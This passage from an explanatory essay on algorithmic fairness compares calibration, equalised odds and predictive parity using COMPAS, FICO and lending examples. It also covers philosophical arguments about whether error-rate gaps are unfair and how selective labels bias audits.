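The other seven of the 12 maximal combinations are pairs to which no other criterion can be added. Four pair demographic parity with equal PPV, equal NPV, equal accuracy or treatment equality. The other three are equal TPR with equal NPV, equal FPR with equal PPV, and equal accuracy with treatment equality.

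Some of these pairs force large differences between the groups on other measures. Equal FPR and equal PPV might appeal to defendants, since both concern mistaken flags. But unless a system makes no false positives, the TPRs must differ by the same factor as the base-rate odds. With the Broward base rates, even a system that flagged every white defendant who was rearrested could flag at most 61% of the Black defendants who were. Defrance and De Bie also found large differences in accuracy between the groups when they applied this pair to COMPAS base rates. They leave methods for training systems that satisfy the maximal combinations to future research.

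### Calibration with one equal error rate

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined how far a risk score can satisfy equalised odds while remaining calibrated within groups. They measured error by the average scores of actual negatives and actual positives, as the balance conditions do. In a calibrated score, the base rate determines how the two errors are related, so one can equalise either error, or a weighted sum of them, across groups, but not two different measures at once unless prediction is perfect.

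One method makes the score worse for the group with the lower error by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of the group contains about the same share of actual positives as the whole group.

For example, suppose group A has a base rate of 0.5 and its actual negatives have an average score of 0.3. Group B has a base rate of 0.4, and its actual negatives average 0.2. If everyone in group B received 0.4, that average would be 0.4. To raise it from 0.2 to 0.3, the method must therefore replace half of the group's scores:

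(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Actual negatives now have the same average score in both groups. But actual positives, who averaged 0.7 in both groups before, now average 0.55 in group B, so equalising one error has created a gap in the other. Half of group B also no longer receives individual predictions.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method does better if the original scores were the best available and must stay calibrated. They tested the method on three datasets.

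- When they predicted high incomes, they could equalise the error for actual positives between men and women, but the gap for actual negatives grew.
- When they predicted heart disease, they weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. Middle-aged and older adults already had similar weighted errors, so the scores needed little change.
- With COMPAS, they could not equalise the average score of actual negatives at all. In a calibrated score, that average can never exceed the group's base rate, and the average for Black defendants was higher than the base rate for white defendants. Even a score that said nothing about individual white defendants would not have been bad enough.

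Pleiss and colleagues conclude that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than combining calibration with a weakened form of equal error rates. They object to making predictions worse for one group. They also object to doing so at random, because people in the same position are then treated differently.

### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar offer a more hopeful combination, a calibrated score whose flags have equal error rates at a single threshold.

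In the earlier example with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, each person's score can be the share of actual positives among people in the same group with the same prediction.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score of unflagged people | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The score is calibrated within both groups. If a lender or judge flags everyone with a score of at least 0.4, the flags are the same as before and still satisfy equalised odds.

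This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the score and the flags are separate outputs and each still fails one of the criteria. The score fails separation, since actual negatives average 0.32 in one group and 0.15 in the other, and the flags fail predictive parity, with PPVs of 80% and 50%. The flags can have equal error rates even though the score fails separation, because they don't record how far each person's score is above or below the threshold.

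Whether the method is possible also depends on the threshold. A set of flags can come from a calibrated score with threshold t only if, in every group, the PPV is at least t and the NPV is above 1 − t. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would fail because only half of the flagged people in the group with the lower base rate are actual positives. Better data make the conditions easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar found that they could remove the COMPAS gaps in error rates at a threshold of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise even one error rate on similar data because they compared average scores, and calibration does not allow the same adjustment to those.

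Reich and Vijaykumar also used data from an American household survey to simulate a lender. The outcome was whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and the groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. They treated a default as ten times as costly as turning away a good customer, and required only equal true positive rates between the groups.

| Scores | TPR, more educated | TPR, less educated | Lender's loss |
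|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, calibrated with equal TPR | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Without sensitive features, most accurate | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equal true positive rates across groups raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, a common attempt at fairness, raised the loss by 14% and made loans harder to get for creditworthy people in both groups.

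The lender in this simulation applies one threshold to everyone, but the method still treats the groups differently because the way it constructs scores depends on group and involves some random changes.

### Adjusting predictions to satisfy equalised odds

Reich and Vijaykumar built on an earlier method by Hardt and colleagues, which gives up calibration and adjusts predictions after training. The earlier method needs only the original prediction, the person's group, and data on how often each combination of the two occurs with each outcome.

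For a yes-no prediction, the method chooses two probabilities for each group: k, the chance that a flagged person keeps the flag, and u, the chance that an unflagged person receives one. The new rates are

new FPR = k × FPR + u × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + u × (1 − TPR).

Let k be the probability that a flagged person keeps the flag, and u the probability that an unflagged person gets one. If k = 1 and u = 0, nothing changes. If both are 0, nobody is flagged, so the false positive and true positive rates are both 0. If both are 1, everybody is flagged and both rates are 1. If k = 0 and u = 1, every prediction is reversed. On an ROC graph, these four cases are the corners of a parallelogram, and other values of k and u reach every point inside it.

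Each group has its own parallelogram. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the parallelograms overlap. The last step is to assign a loss to each kind of mistake and find the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve easily, because the expected loss and the conditions are all linear in the four probabilities.

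Applying the method to the Broward counts, with both kinds of mistake equally costly, gives the following result.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 44.8% | 38.3% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 61.6% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 61.6% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 50.3% | 34.8% | 47.5% |

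To equalize error rates between the groups, the court would cancel a random 15% of the flags on Black defendants and flag a random 19% of the unflagged white defendants. It would make about 214 more mistakes among the 6,150 defendants. Accuracy would fall in both groups, and the gap in positive predictive value would grow from 4 percentage points to 12.

A score offers better options than a yes-no prediction because it contains more information. With a score, each group has an ROC curve instead of a single point. Choosing at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their positions on the curve. This means flagging everyone above the higher threshold, no one below the lower one, and those in between with a fixed probability.

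Equalised odds usually requires randomising some decisions, because fixed thresholds satisfy it only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and the curves may not cross at a useful point. Elsewhere, the better-predicted group has to operate at a point below its own curve, which no fixed threshold can achieve. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates (TPRs). A continuous ROC curve passes through every TPR from 0 to 1, so one fixed threshold for each group is enough.

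Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible one, adjusting it in this way gives the best possible predictor that satisfies equalised odds. If the score is only close to the best, the adjusted predictor is also close to the best that satisfies equalised odds. This supports training a system for accuracy and dealing with fairness afterwards. But Pleiss and colleagues cite work by Woodworth and others showing that, under certain assumptions, adjustment after training can give worse results than other methods.

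### The FICO credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They grouped the scores by race as Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Here, a flag means the person gets a loan, and an actual positive is someone who doesn't default.

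Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans, and 82% of people with that score did not default. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at that rate. For such a lender, lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. They calculated the lender's profit under five policies.

| Policy | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
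|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each group, where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two for each group, with coin tosses in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One for each group | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind policies, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this gap, and equal opportunity removed it. Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

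Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use this better information to turn away a larger share of white defaulters than of other defaulters. Equalised odds forbids this because it requires defaulters in every group to have the same chance of getting a loan. It also makes lending more cautious, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get loans.

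The percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan, because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. They put the default rate on new loans at about 2% for people at the usual threshold.

### Where the cost comes from and who bears it

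When two groups have different base rates, demographic parity forces errors even on someone who knows every outcome in advance. A system that flags a share f of each group must misclassify at least the difference between f and that group's base rate. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 12 percentage points in Broward County. Smola and Smola cite a related result by Zhao and Gordon that a system must make errors if its inputs look the same for both groups but the groups' base rates differ.

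Equal error rates impose no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies them whatever the base rates. The accuracy lost by requiring them depends on how hard the outcome is to predict. Every group must be at the same point on the graph, and that point can't lie above any group's ROC curve, so the worst-predicted group limits performance for all of them. When the worst-predicted group differs from point to point, as in the Broward example, every group can lose accuracy.

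When two groups have the same FPR and TPR, the shares flagged differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the adjusted Broward predictions, this is 12.1 × 0.23, or 2.8 points. Demographic parity therefore nearly holds as well, mainly because the predictions are poor. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the difference would be almost 10 points. Smola and Smola derived the exact trade-off between fairness and predictive information for features that partly conceal which group a person belongs to. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive information.

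Hardt and colleagues regard some of these costs as an advantage because they give lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to collect better data on a small group, and creditworthy people in that group then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group, so it loses money if it can't tell them apart from defaulters. It can reduce those losses by collecting better data. Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive, because poor predictions for one group, however small, limit performance for everybody. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting predictions only when collecting better data is no longer an option.

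The argument is convincing for a lender that would lose 20% of its profit, but weaker where the decision-maker doesn't bear the consequences of its own mistakes. In the Broward example, about 117 fewer Black defendants and about 221 more white defendants would be flagged but not rearrested. If a flag meant jail, the defendants wrongly flagged would suffer most of the harm, and they can't improve the court's data.

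## What a gap does and does not show about unfairness

Whether removing a gap is worth the drawbacks depends on whether the gap is unfair. The size or existence of a gap is rarely enough to tell, because error rates can differ between groups even when a court knows everyone's risk exactly and applies the same rule to everyone.

### One rule, unequal error rates

Suppose every defendant's risk of reoffending is either 0.2 or 0.6, and a court flags only those at 0.6. Group one has 50 people at each level. Group two has 80 at 0.2 and 20 at 0.6. If people reoffend in exactly the expected numbers, the results are as follows.

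| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, would not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| PPV | 30 / 50 = 60% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| NPV | 40 / 50 = 80% | 64 / 80 = 80% |
| FPR | 20 / 60 = 33% | 8 / 72 = 11% |
| TPR | 30 / 40 = 75% | 12 / 28 = 43% |

People with the same risk get the same result regardless of group, and both predictive values are equal across the groups. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group one are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group two.

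The difference arises because error rates average over the whole group, including people far from the threshold. In group one, 20 of the 60 people who would not reoffend had a risk of 0.6, while in group two only 8 of 72 did. The FPR therefore depends on how many people have each level of risk as well as on where the court sets the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a threshold is even-handed depends on how it treats marginal cases, the people close to it, but the statistics mostly describe people farther away.

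In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors trace the idea to economic research on discrimination by human decision-makers. Researchers could not observe the threshold a police officer uses, so they tried to infer it from statistics, and false positive rates turned out to be a poor guide. An auditor with access to an algorithm can look up its threshold, so there is less need to infer it.

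Predictive values are averages too, and they are equal here only because everyone with a flag has the same risk.

### The argument for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors give an argument for applying one threshold to everyone. Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. On average, detaining the defendant is worth

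p − c.

The court does best if it detains everyone whose p is at least c and releases everyone else. The cutoff c is the same for every group, so any rule that treats equally risky people differently by group does worse.

Equal false positive rates usually require such a rule. To raise group two's rate to 33% in the example, the court would have to detain 20 people in group two with a risk of 0.2 while releasing everyone with that risk in group one. To lower group one's rate to 11%, it would have to release about 33 of the 50 people in group one with a risk of 0.6 while detaining everyone with that risk in group two.

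Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors proved that the best rule with equal FPRs sets a threshold for each group, and that these thresholds almost always differ. The proof starts from a rule that detains some lower-risk people and releases some higher-risk people in the same group. Releasing a lower-risk person reduces the FPR by more than detaining a higher-risk person increases it, so the court can replace the lower-risk detainees with a larger number of higher-risk people without changing the FPR. The number of mistaken detentions stays the same, so the increase in detentions consists entirely of people who would have committed a crime.

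"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" analysed data on 3,377 Broward County defendants, using a risk model that excluded race and predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. A single threshold that detained 30% of all defendants detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising these last two rates while detaining the same number of people would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of detainees would have been people whom the single threshold would have released. Separate thresholds by race would probably also face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to government decisions.

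The argument assumes that detention costs the same for everyone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, shows how the threshold depends on the harm of each mistake. If correct decisions count as zero, the threshold is

harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative).

With harms of 1 and 3, the threshold is 25%. If detention did twice as much harm to members of one group, their threshold would be 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. Long finds many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify separate thresholds. The right difference between thresholds would then depend on the difference in harm, and would not necessarily equalise the FPRs.

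The argument also takes p as given, but a person's estimated risk depends on what the court knows. Suppose one more record would split group one's 50 people at 0.6 into 25 at 0.4 and 25 at 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the court would then flag only the 25 at 0.8, of whom five would not reoffend. Group one's FPR would fall from 33% to 8%, below group two's 11%. The risk estimates would be accurate both before and after, and the threshold would stay the same. Using a single threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a gap is fair, since the gap may exist only because the court collected too little information about one group. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors accept that better data can lower error rates, and they advise inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

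A different objection, from Kasy (2024) in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, is that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximum profit, and so reflect the decision-maker's interests instead of those of disadvantaged groups. This objection is strong against a lender's threshold, which is set where the lender breaks even. It is weaker against a court's threshold if c includes the harm of detention to the defendant.

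### The philosophical case against equal error rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, even if removing them had no drawbacks. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives a B to a paper that deserves an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
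| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are mistaken | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserves an A but gets a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in the other. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first kind of complaint non-comparative and the second comparative.

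Long argues that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher uses the same rubric there and 20% of Bs are mistaken in each section. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, then nobody can complain of unfairness because of it, and so the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The argument depends on the premise that Filbert would have got the same grade in Section 1. Long stipulates this, but it doesn't follow from the counts. If the teacher's mistakes depended only on what a paper deserved, A papers would get Bs equally often in both sections, but they get them 10% of the time in Section 1 and 40% of the time in Section 2. The A papers in Section 2 may happen to look weaker, in which case Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section. Or the teacher may expect less of Section 2 and mark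 its papers down, in which case Filbert would have done better in Section 1 and his complaint would be justified.

Long also argues that requiring equal FPRs leads to implausible recommendations. Suppose a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. With the Broward base rates, equalising the FPRs would mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. If unequal FPRs were unfair, he argues, there would always be some reason to make this kind of adjustment, and here there seems to be none. This defeats the claim that equal FPRs matter everywhere, but someone could still hold that unequal FPRs are objectionable only when a flag is a burden, or that the right response to a gap is to collect better data rather than to move thresholds.

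Hedden uses a system that predicts coin tosses to argue that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The system predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
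| Labels | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |

All four rates differ although the base rates are equal, because the coins in room B are closer to the threshold and harder to predict.

One clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is always necessary, so Hedden's conclusion follows if the system is fair. In *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They argue that the coin labels state each coin's own chance, whereas real systems judge people by data about other people. Will Fleisher answers in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* (forthcoming in *Ergo*) that the labels could instead come from past flips of other coins made in the same factory run, and the system would still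 seem fair.

Fleisher's version repairs the counterexample, but real groups still differ from its rooms. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, are bases of historical oppression and affect people's features and behaviour. He also expects real groups with equal base rates to have fairly similar distributions of risk. If he is right, a large gap between such groups would be more surprising than a gap between the rooms, and would need an explanation.

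### Gaps as evidence

Hedden's conclusion leaves room for a gap to be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman (2020) defends a view of this kind in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that equal predictive values concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If this ratio is much higher in one group, the system may be giving less weight to false positives in that group. She regards an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself.

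In the court example, the ratio is 20 to 10 in group one and 8 to 16 in group two, even though the court gave the two mistakes the same relative weight in both groups. One can therefore infer unequal weights from unequal ratios only if the groups have similar distributions of risk. Hellman claims only that unequal ratios are grounds for suspicion, which the example does not refute, but it shows that the suspicion can be wrong and that checking the threshold could dispel it.

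Fleisher extends the idea to all the statistical criteria, treating a gap as evidence of unfairness that further information can outweigh or cancel. Suppose a school gives cash grants to students at risk of dropping out, and the false positive rate is higher for Black students. Among students who would have stayed anyway, a larger share of Black students than of other students then get grants. This is some evidence of unfairness, but it loses its force if the auditor learns that the school deliberately favours Black students to redress past wrongs, which Fleisher considers fair.

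A gap is stronger evidence of unfairness the more surprising it would be if the system were fair. Fleisher gives the example of a credit score that borrowers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. If the score is calibrated and the groups are known to have different base rates, a gap in the FPR is expected, so it is no evidence of unfairness. Yet he considers the FPR gap in COMPAS strong enough evidence to outweigh its calibration, although base rates differ there too. The two judgments are consistent only because the first is about whether the credit score informs both groups equally well, while the second is about whether criminal justice as a whole treats Black people fairly. The COMPAS gap is therefore better evidence about the society in which the score is used than about how the score was made.

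Fleisher also warns against removing the evidence without removing the unfairness. Raising the scores of white defendants until the false positive rates matched would make COMPAS look fairer, but Black defendants would be no better off.

### Gaps as wrongs

Some people think that a gap can be unfair in itself, not just evidence of unfairness. Chouldechova's calculation supports this view by showing that when being flagged leads to a penalty, a gap in false positive rates produces a gap between groups in the average punishment of people who would not reoffend. But the calculation does not show whether those are the right people to compare.

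Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race, sex or similar traits. Under this principle, the dispute about the court in the example is over what justifies detention. If the fact that a person would reoffend justifies it, the court is unfair, because people who would not reoffend have a 33% chance of being flagged in one group and 11% in the other. If a person's risk justifies it, the court is fair, because people with the same risk have the same chance of being flagged.

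Long takes the second position because a court has to act on what it can know. He agrees that when organisers know exactly who qualifies for a trip but have too few places, qualified men and women should have equal chances in a lottery. Under uncertainty, he thinks equalising those chances makes no sense. But every defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has done nothing to deserve jail, even if the court cannot know this, and so has a complaint. To show that this is a complaint about group inequality, one must also explain why the difference between the groups matters morally when the difference between Hedden's rooms does not.

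Fleisher attributes the groups' different rearrest rates in Broward County to unfair social structures, probably including unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. He argues that a score that passes on these disparities adds to the injustice. On this view, even an accurate risk estimate is not a neutral basis for punishment.

The objection covers two situations that need different remedies. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) distinguishes distorted data from real differences in how often the predicted event happens. If biased policing has distorted the records, the estimated risks are wrong, and even supporters of a single threshold should want to correct them. If past injustice has made people's actual risks differ, correcting the data will not remove the gap. The objection then depends on the moral premise that a court should not add to the effects of earlier injustice, even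 when its predictions are accurate.

Hedden responds that the algorithm may be the wrong place to intervene. He compares it to a congestion charge that weighs most heavily on poorer drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, rather than abandon the charge or exempt those drivers. He concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to change the algorithm, even though he would not call it unfair. In practice this brings him close to his opponents, though they still disagree about where the unfairness lies.

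But Fleisher goes too far when he says that a fair risk score in a just society would have equal false positive rates as well as calibration. The coin example shows that equal base rates would not be enough for that. The groups would also need sufficiently similar distributions of risk.

### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to avoid choosing between error rates and predictive values by comparing groups differently. According to Fleisher, Beigang uses matching to produce versions of separation and sufficiency that are more compatible with each other than the originals.

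In the court example, suppose an auditor matches the groups by risk, comparing 50 people with a risk of 0.2 and 20 people with a risk of 0.6 from each group. Each matched group then contains 12 true positives, 8 false positives, 10 false negatives and 40 true negatives, so all four rates are equal across groups. Matching removes the part of the gap that came from different mixes of risk.

The result depends on choosing the right features to match on. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, matching people by arrest records would conceal the effect of that policing. A bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood would also pass an audit that matched them by neighbourhood. Fleisher objects that the procedure needs idealised assumptions that real cases often fail to meet, and that counterexamples to the original criteria still apply. Matching is therefore most useful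 for measuring how much of a gap certain features account for. Chouldechova did something similar for COMPAS by adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and charge, and a substantial gap remained.

### Two causal stories with the same numbers

The uncertainty about Filbert's teacher is an example of a general problem. Hardt and colleagues described two ways a score could come about, one of which looks much more discriminatory than the other, and proved that both can produce exactly the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score.

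The first story uses the measurement X from their example of matching ROC curves, read here as an applicant's financial record. X satisfies separation, but 88% of one group (A = +1) would repay, against 12% of the other (A = −1). A lender can therefore predict better by also using group membership, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. By Bayes' rule,

odds of repaying = e^(2A) × e^(2X) = e^(2(X + A)).

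The first factor is the group's base-rate odds, and the second is the evidence from the person's record. The best score is therefore X + A.

In the second story, the lender looks only at income, measured on a suitable scale as Z. The groups have different incomes, but people with the same income are equally likely to repay whatever their group, with odds of e^(2Z). The best score is Z. If Z has the same distribution in each group as X + A had in the first story, every combination of group, score and outcome is equally common in the two stories.

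| | Score uses group | Score uses income |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, one from each group, who both score 0 | The one from the group with the lower base rate has a better record | They have the same income |
| Chance of repaying at a score of 0 | 50% in both groups | 50% in both groups |
| Gap in both the TPR and the FPR with a threshold of 0 | Nearly 48 points | Nearly 48 points |
| Effect of subtracting A from the score | The lender stops using group | The lender starts using group |

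No observational measure can distinguish the two stories, because every such measure, including error rates, predictive values and calibration, has the same value in both. The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to correct a gap automatically. Subtracting A gives a score that satisfies separation in both stories. In the first story, this stops the lender from penalising people for their group, but in the second it makes the lender treat people with the same income differently because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

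Seeing the inputs may not be enough either, because an auditor also has to know what they mean. If a dataset contains three unlabelled columns and the third is the sum of the other two, a score based on the third column is consistent with both explanations. The first is correct if someone calculated that column by adding a group adjustment to a financial record, while the second is possible if the column is a measured income.

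An auditor with access to the system could change an applicant's group, or a stand-in for it, while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the score changes. The auditor could also study what causes repayment, for example by checking whether a person becomes more likely to repay after their income rises. This evidence would show which story was true, but the second story would still leave a moral question if past discrimination explained the difference in incomes.

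### What an auditor can conclude

Hardt and colleagues regard violations of their criterion as concerns that need investigation, not as proof of unfairness. A gap still supports some definite conclusions if the recorded outcomes are correct and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The table covers the case where the rate is higher in group one than in group two.

| Higher rate in group one | What the auditor can conclude | What the gap alone does not show |
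|---|---|---|
| TPR | Actual positives are more likely to get a flag in group one. If a flag is a benefit, actual positives in group two miss out more often. | That group one faced a lower threshold, or that the system used group membership |
| FPR | Actual negatives are more likely to get a mistaken flag in group one. If a flag is a burden, they bear more of it. | That a flag is more likely to be mistaken in group one |
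| PPV | A flag means a higher chance of a positive outcome in group one. Anyone who reads all flags alike will misjudge at least one group. | That group one faced a higher threshold, or that the underlying score is miscalibrated |
| NPV | The absence of a flag means a higher chance of a negative outcome in group one. | That the system misses a smaller share of group one's actual positives |

If the system produces a score, the auditor should next compare outcome rates at each score. If the rates differ between groups, the same score means different things for each group, and the developer should find out why. If the rates match and the threshold is the same for everyone, the gap comes from differences in how the groups' scores are distributed, and the auditor should ask whether limited data on one group or a real difference in risk explains it.

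Comparing both the TPR and the FPR can narrow down the explanations for a gap. Lowering a threshold can raise both rates but cannot raise one and reduce the other. So if a group has a higher FPR and a lower TPR, a different threshold on the same ROC curve cannot explain the gap, and the flags must distinguish positives from negatives less well in that group. Room B in Hedden's example has this pattern only because its coins were harder to predict. Among real borrowers or defendants, the same pattern is a good reason to check whether better data would reduce the errors.

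## Why the true outcome is needed, and what follows when it is seen only for some people

An auditor who knows only people's groups and the system's predictions can't calculate error rates or predictive values, because these depend on which people are actual positives. If a system flags 30 of the 100 people in a group, the auditor knows that it flagged 30%, but not how many of the 30 flagged or the 70 not flagged are actual positives.

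| | Only the 30 flagged people are positives | Only the 70 unflagged people are positives |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 30 / 30 = 100% | 0 / 70 = 0% |
| TNR | 70 / 70 = 100% | 0 / 30 = 0% |
| PPV | 30 / 30 = 100% | 0 / 30 = 0% |
| NPV | 70 / 70 = 100% | 0 / 70 = 0% |

Both columns fit the same predictions, so the auditor cannot tell from the predictions which is right. The same is true for a second group, so the gap in TPR between the groups could be anything up to 100 percentage points in either direction. Without outcomes, the only disparity the auditor can measure is the gap in the share of each group flagged, which is what demographic parity is about.

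A reliable base rate from another source, such as a survey, is not enough to determine the error rates or predictive values. If 40 of the 100 people are positives and 30 people are flagged, the number of flagged positives could still be anything from 0 to 30. The TPR could then be anywhere from 0% to 75%, and the PPV anywhere from 0% to 100%. Knowing the number of flagged positives would determine all four rates. If it is 24, for example, the TPR is 60%, the FPR 10%, the PPV 80% and the NPV 77%. But getting that number requires finding out the true outcomes of the people flagged.

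### Outcomes that appear only after certain decisions

Records often contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them, and a benefits agency learns about fraud only in the cases it investigates. The usual name for this difficulty, selective labels, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

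Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors decide whom to test partly from the tracing and partly from clinical information that the models don't have.

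How much missing outcomes bias these measures depends on why the outcomes are missing. If the chance of having a recorded outcome depends only on the prediction, the flagged people with recorded outcomes are a representative sample of all flagged people, and the PPV is correct. If it depends only on the true outcome, the recorded positives are a representative sample of all positives, and the TPR is correct. The relevant condition must hold within each group.

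| People with a recorded outcome | Rates an auditor can calculate |
|---|---|
| Flagged people only, as when an agency investigates only flagged cases | PPV |
| Unflagged people only, as when a court releases only defendants without a flag | NPV |
| Random samples of flagged and of unflagged people | PPV and NPV, and also TPR and FPR after scaling each sample up to full size |
| Random samples of actual positives and of actual negatives | TPR and FPR, and also PPV and NPV if the base rate is available |
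| People chosen by an official who weighs other evidence | None without further assumptions |

A TPR calculated only from people with recorded outcomes can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a bank lends to everyone it predicts will repay and to nobody else. Repayment is recorded only for borrowers, all of whom had a positive prediction, so the recorded TPR is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. In their lending simulation, three existing methods that tried to limit the gap, but measured it only among accepted applicants, ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 for a method that ignored fairness.

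### Reoffenders wrongly kept in ProPublica's data

ProPublica's COMPAS data are an accidental example of sampling by outcome. The criminal records ProPublica collected ran until about 1 April 2016, so two years of follow-up were possible only for defendants who took the COMPAS questionnaire by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people who had not reoffended. ProPublica kept everyone who reoffended within two years, including 998 people who took the questionnaire after the cutoff, whom Barenstein removed.

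| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 1,216 | 841 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| FPR | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| FNR | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| PPV | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| NPV | 68.8% | 76.1% |

The correction did not change the FPR, because the FPR counts only people who did not reoffend and the correction removed none of them. The FNR counts only people who did reoffend, so it would change only if COMPAS had flagged the 998 at a different rate from the other reoffenders. It had flagged 62% of the 998 and 63% of the others, so the FNR barely changed. The gap could have been larger, because people with a shorter follow-up had to reoffend quickly to enter the data.

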